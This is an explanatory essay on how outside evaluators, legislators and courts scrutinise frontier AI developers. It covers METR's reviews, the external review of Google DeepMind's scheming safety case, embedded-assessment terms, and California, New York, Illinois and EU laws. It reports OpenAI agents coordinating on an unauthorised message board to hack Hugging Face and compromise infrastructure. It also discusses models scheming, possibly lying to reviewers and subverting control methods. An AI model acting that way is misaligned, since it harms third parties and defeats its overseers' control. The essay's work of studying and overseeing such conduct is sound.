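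That turned out to be wrong. In April, METR finished reviewing another Anthropic report, and this time it examined the survey more closely. The resulting *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this. The survey had other flaws too. Its most sceptical option was that the chance was below 50%, so an employee who put it at 40% and one who put it at almost zero would have ticked the same box. METR's first review had repeated Anthropic's summary of the survey, and METR found the error only in the second review, when it had the questionnaire.

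In the later review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible sign that it could automate a key field of research. Public use provides reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but that evidence does not exist before release, when a review could do the most good. All the METR reviews discussed here were of models that Anthropic had already released, so they improved the company's arguments but could not affect the decision to release.

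The reviews also became outdated quickly. Anthropic published its risk update on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost three weeks before METR finished its review of the section on automated research, and METR's conclusion does not apply to that model.

### The review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, without access to confidential material. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the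 reviewers.

The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The company drew on a comparison with employees, arguing that since ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, it should also stop a less skilled model.

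Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people had caused great damage under ordinary oversight without special stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, one bad change got past the normal checks. A model that could make such changes might do similar damage without being especially good at deception.

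These were accidents, however, whereas Google DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. Whether they are good examples also depends on what counts as severe harm, which the safety case did not define. The reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than that. The CrowdStrike outage cost more, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but it would hardly meet the definition Google DeepMind had given in another paper, of incidents that "significantly harm humanity". The reviewers' more basic complaint still holds, because nobody can check a claim that a model will not cause severe harm without a definition of severe harm.

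Barrett and colleagues also found that the safety case covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

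Barrett and colleagues report no change to the safety case, or to how Google DeepMind used the model, as a result of their review. METR could question Anthropic's staff and wait for a revised draft, and it got the company to correct its argument. Barrett and colleagues needed only a public document and could publish whatever they concluded without a company's approval, but they had to guess at facts that one conversation with the developer might have settled.

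## Evaluators working inside the companies, and who controls what they publish

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could publish whatever they concluded, but they had to guess at facts that only the company knew. Embedded evaluators can look up many of those facts but need the company's agreement to publish them.

### Five powers over a report

A company can exercise editorial control over an outside assessment in five ways. It can set the scope by deciding which questions, models and dates the evaluators may examine. It can refuse access to records or interviews that they need within that scope. It can redact confidential material from the finished report, delay publication, or veto it permanently.

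A company can often use its other powers to achieve the effect of a veto. For example, a right to redact all non-public information could let it remove almost all of a report's findings, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Control over scope is even harder for readers to notice than visible redactions, because they can't tell which questions the company ruled out beforehand unless the evaluators are free to mention them.

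Both Anthropic and OpenAI could veto some of METR's work in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR disclosed in June that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring of AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently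 disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing.

### The Hugging Face review

METR got somewhat better terms for its review of the Hugging Face break-in, which overlapped with that pilot. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

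The return visits improved the evidence a good deal. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated the attack, and handed over 1,196 transcripts. METR estimated that it ended up with just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The evaluators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the unreleased research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

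Six days was very little time to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and conceded that it might not have noticed if these agents had lied. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

#### What the agreed scope left out

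OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

The scope excluded three questions from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and planned fixes.

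OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, and METR's evidence supported this. But agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report alongside METR's 91-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report also covers the period before the attack and the days after it. METR did not see that report in advance or check it, so readers have only OpenAI's account of those periods.

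In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. METR's review can't help anyone judge that allegation, however well it answered its seven questions, because the question of a wider pattern was excluded.

#### What OpenAI removed

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the public version that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

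In a footnote, the evaluators also say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and they admit that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. METR deserves credit for the admission, but it means that even a report with no redactions could be milder than what the evaluators would have written if developers had been required to let them in.

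### The dismissal of three researchers

In September OpenAI's security staff asked three of the company's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. The security staff saw that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

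Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face review. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him denying that he ever shared the company's intellectual property.

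All three had pressed OpenAI to avoid new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder to follow. Korbak believes he lost his job for this.

Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and the dismissals of the three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not said publicly what else the three did.

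Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the two sides have published. Someone leaking trade secrets would set messages to disappear, but so would many people who just want privacy. OpenAI may be withholding the details for legal reasons, or because it has no good case.

On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's safety committee, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. Clear rules would help whichever account of the dismissals is right, because employees who know which subjects are off limits can speak freely about everything else.

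### METR at Anthropic

A week after that letter, on 15 October, Anthropic gave its staff such a rule. It had admitted six METR employees, and it encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's basic design) remain off limits. METR's team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

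Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had earlier sought more control over publication but became more open during the talks.

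Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, if the question is important enough. The METR team cannot share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

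Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is surely that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. METR also has no regulator to back it in a dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic can therefore still block publication of an outside review of one of the gravest dangers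 it reports on. Secrecy is easier to justify here than elsewhere because details about weapons can help attackers, but narrow redactions would protect those details too. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's announcement of 16 November covers four quite different engagements. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine intermediate versions of the model and records of what the model did. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

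Goodfire's researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The comparison is fair, since a report written mainly for the company's researchers is of little use to anyone else.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them, or would try to subvert those used on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish one report on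 the training claim and another on the other three.

Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and must approve each member of the team. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives or go directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

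The table compares the best-documented arrangements on the five powers.

| Power | Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Refuse access | OpenAI chose what data to supply; METR could ask for more | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | For technical, security or intellectual property reasons; OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI decides on each request; Transluce publishes the outcome |
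| Redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | None reported | None reported | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None reported | None | Partial, over what employees say | Partial, over results on internal-only models |

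According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but hard to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning. Reviews can also arrive late even when the company has no formal power to delay them. For example, METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

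The restriction on internal-only models may be the most serious limit on Transluce's pilot. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar tendency in an unreleased model, it could tell the foundation's safety committee but not the public.

#### What employees tell Apollo

Under an unusual rule that Apollo accepted, it may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a planned test to meet a deadline, for example, Apollo could look for a gap in the test records and report any it found. If the records were unclear, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could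 report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

The rule makes some sense, because people repeat rumours and misremember things. But it works worst where staff are the only source, for instance on whether managers pressed them to hurry. OpenAI also selects the employees who talk to Apollo, though Apollo can propose names, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore cannot report something awkward to them in confidence. This comes only weeks after OpenAI dismissed three people over their contacts with outsiders. In October METR had asked developers to allow private interviews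 with staff.

### Two engagements on the assurance scale

AVERI's AI Assurance Levels, which range from AAL-1 to AAL-4 based on how much an auditor has to take on trust, are useful for comparing the Transluce and Anthropic engagements. Both are voluntary assessments and neither has an official level, so the placements below are rough.

Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1 because it is short, covers a few models, and relies mostly on evidence that OpenAI selects. Some of that evidence, such as transcripts from training, is closer to what an AAL-2 auditor would see. To reach AAL-2, Transluce would need records of how OpenAI used its computing power, which could reveal models missing from the sample. It would also need interviews across several departments and documents showing what managers did when a test went badly. OpenAI and Transluce plan to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early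 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. That would supply part of what AAL-2 requires, but the computing records would still be missing.

METR's placement at Anthropic looks like AAL-2 if METR makes full use of its access. Its team can compare written policies with internal records and question the people involved. To reach AAL-3, METR would need complete computing records, all the training data, a standing place in release decisions over several years, and the architecture, which Anthropic now withholds.

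A single level of access hides differences between kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often have too little model access, information and time, and that any of these shortages can weaken their work. Transluce fares best on information and worst on time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what this means in practice.

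### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

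Balesni, who saw some of the negotiations before he left, wrote that outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said they would see some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than what Altman promised.

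The worry about security has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who moves between rival companies could also unintentionally carry secrets between them. These are reasons to vet people, supervise devices and close off particular subjects, as Anthropic did, but they do not explain why an approved evaluator on a company laptop should need permission to talk to an engineer about safety.

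OpenAI has not kept the promise as Altman worded it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo calls its pilot a first step, and in October it argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify the same four claims it will now examine in four months. But a company may reasonably start small with a new and risky arrangement, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the critics, considers the pilots a reasonable first step. The assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 will be a fair test of whether OpenAI meant them as one.

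### How to read a redacted report

Readers can still learn something from a redacted report, but how much depends on what the evaluator may say about the missing parts. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 reports, 20 have lost something important to redaction. If evaluators may warn readers and do so in nine out of ten such cases, 18 of those 20 will carry a warning. Only two of the 82 reports without a warning, or about 2%, will mislead readers. If evaluators may not mention redactions, no report will carry a warning, and a reader who picks one at random has a 20% chance of being misled. The right to object in public is therefore very useful to readers, even though it reveals no secrets.

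By this reasoning, METR's statement on the Hugging Face report is fairly strong evidence that the report discloses any omissions important to its conclusions. METR included a similar statement in its risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Readers of the monitoring pilot's summary have no such reassurance.

The statement covers only what the evaluators saw and wanted to publish, not records they never received or questions outside the scope. A company can also leave evidence out of its own report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns an Anthropic report that relies substantially on non-public evidence but contains no specific redactions. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw no redactions might have concluded that the argument was complete.

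Unfavourable findings in a redacted report are generally more credible than reassuring ones. The company could challenge them before publication and had some power to remove the evidence for them, so those that remain have survived hostile review. One example is METR's finding that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A reassuring conclusion has faced no such opposition and may depend on evidence the company selected, so it deserves weight only if the evaluators could choose what to examine.

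Someone independent of both the evaluator and the company could read the full report on the public's behalf. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee that can halt a release, but the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it. Transluce's terms do not provide for any public authority to receive the unredacted findings.

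## Public oversight: who can act on what is found

Public oversight is scrutiny by bodies that are accountable to the public and can compel information or a change of conduct. A court, for example, can order a company to hand over records and punish it for refusing. Institutes like Transluce and METR inform the public, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. When OpenAI excluded the training of its agents from the Hugging Face review, METR could only accept the terms or decline the review. A public authority that wanted Transluce's unredacted findings about OpenAI would have to demand them.

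Few US bodies have both this power and the knowledge to use it well. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that several attorneys general had shown interest in the Hugging Face breach, but that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Until one exists, a published finding has consequences only if a legislator, regulator, court, insurer, customer or employee acts on it.

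### From METR's report to the Senate

METR and Redwood Research published their review of the breach on 26 August 2026. Two weeks later Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, cited it in a letter to Sam Altman. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI reckless for continuing to test when it knew its agents were misbehaving. He opened an investigation and sent 16 questions, including a request for every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. METR had agreed not to examine in its review whether there was a wider pattern, so Hawley was requesting information that METR had been unable to pursue.

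OpenAI had already missed a deadline set by members of the House of Representatives, who asked for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week late. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. According to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

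Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He told the senators that, according to METR's review, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

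Painter mainly urged the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents behave in ways nobody wanted. Several senators agreed, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their products cause. Other senators worried that strict rules would let China get ahead. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

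Altman had declined Hawley's invitation to attend, as a witness is free to do. A subpoena is harder to ignore, but someone still has to enforce it. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath at the hearing, while SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI. A Reuters story on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes a proposal that six House members from both parties made days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Another bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The FRONTIER Act is also still a bill, not law.

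The November elections improved the prospects for such bills, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass them. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they will have 56 Senate seats and need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress could get that many votes. Both measures would mostly make more information available, which is also what Painter asked for.

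### What the law already requires

Three states impose most of the specific legal duties on American frontier developers. The European Union's rules also apply to American companies that sell there.

| Law | Main threshold | Start | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
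| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025; penalties from August 2026 | Independent external evaluation, with exceptions, for companies that sign the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

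SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists failure to comply with the framework among the punishable violations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

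These reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts incident reports, these summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. From January 2027 the office must publish an aggregated, anonymised summary of incidents each year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). SB 53 may therefore give officials a good deal of information that METR and AI Now will never see.

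The breach of Hugging Face exposed a large gap in California's AI law. OpenAI did not have to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. ZwillGen summarises the definition more broadly, to include conduct that materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. A prosecutor might argue for the broader reading, but the duty is weak if a company can plausibly think it does not cover hundreds of agents attacking another business.

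New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act. Negotiators removed it after months of industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and the rules on safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer that first meets the law's threshold after the audit rules begin has 90 days before they apply to it. Developers must publish a summary of each audit. Davis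 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because companies rarely build a separate model for one state.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass while one that acts more safely fails to meet its own stricter framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that state laws largely ask companies to write a safety plan and follow it. An audit still makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive plan and ignore it, but none of the three state laws requires a model to pass a safety test before release. Dario Amodei called for such a requirement in a June essay quoted by the California State Assembly's staff, arguing that government should be able to block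 or reverse the release of a model that fails, as it can with aircraft.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue would cover a $1 million fine in 12 minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding of guilt could hurt a company more than the fine. European fines can be much larger. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion.

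Europe's code of practice is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. MINT Research, citing AVERI, reports that signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can do without outside evaluators in two main cases, when its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when it has searched early and publicly for a qualified evaluator and found none. In a field of a few dozen organisations, the second exception could become a common excuse. The AI Act itself goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, whether or not the developer has signed the code. An institute appointed this way would have the legal backing that METR lacks at Anthropic.

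### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a small campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, compared the release with the framework. It alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the special safeguards that the framework required at that level, which were meant to protect against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work.

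Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and had explained its reading of the framework in the system card. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement.

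The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings of how well AI completes long tasks unaided. It added that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may have been right about the model, but its defence is still worrying. A company that can decide what its own rules mean in the document announcing a release can escape almost any of them. An independent auditor would at least have had to decide which reading was reasonable and explain why. SB 53 does not require an audit, and only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint had produced a public denial and an admission of ambiguous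 wording, but no public ruling on who was right.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. Those documents gave a group with a handful of staff enough evidence to accuse one of the world's largest AI companies of breaking a particular rule. But the group could not force OpenAI to release the test results behind the company's judgement, and it had no right to an answer from the state.

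### How California would license a verifier

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws on outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. Virginia's governor had already approved a bill on a framework for such organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, although McNerney's office calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

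The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. An auditor that wants to become an IVO would then submit evidence of its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency would consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result.

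An IVO could lose its designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending it, and these must take account of six kinds of failure:

- departing from appropriate standards
- misrepresenting something important in an application, audit report or disclosure
- having a conflict of interest that impairs independence
- keeping inadequate records
- behaving in a way that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
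- lapses in cybersecurity

If an IVO's lead assessor negotiated a job with a developer while writing a report on it, and the IVO left this out of its disclosures, the agency could treat this as both a conflict of interest and a misrepresentation. It could then suspend the IVO or end its designation, but only if someone noticed. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, starting at least a year after its designation. It may redact sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. This rule is better than the terms of some embedded assessments, but the report covers the IVO's own affairs, not what it found at the companies.

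The rule on payment forbids only the crudest kind of influence. A developer can still choose its IVO, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there. The threat of losing a designation would discourage lenient reports if the agency checked some of the IVOs' work itself, but SB 813 does not require such checks.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Under an early draft, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek an IVO's approval, and to choose a lenient IVO. Lawmakers dropped the presumption, so an audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, which seems a sensible compromise. Demand may instead come from Illinois, where developers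 will need an auditor from the same month in which California's rules are due.

### Courts, insurers and buyers

Courts can compel a company to hand over evidence and to change its conduct, but only after someone with a legal claim sues. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their AI safety laws, so plaintiffs have to rely on older law. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's law on computer access. The group sought no damages but asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

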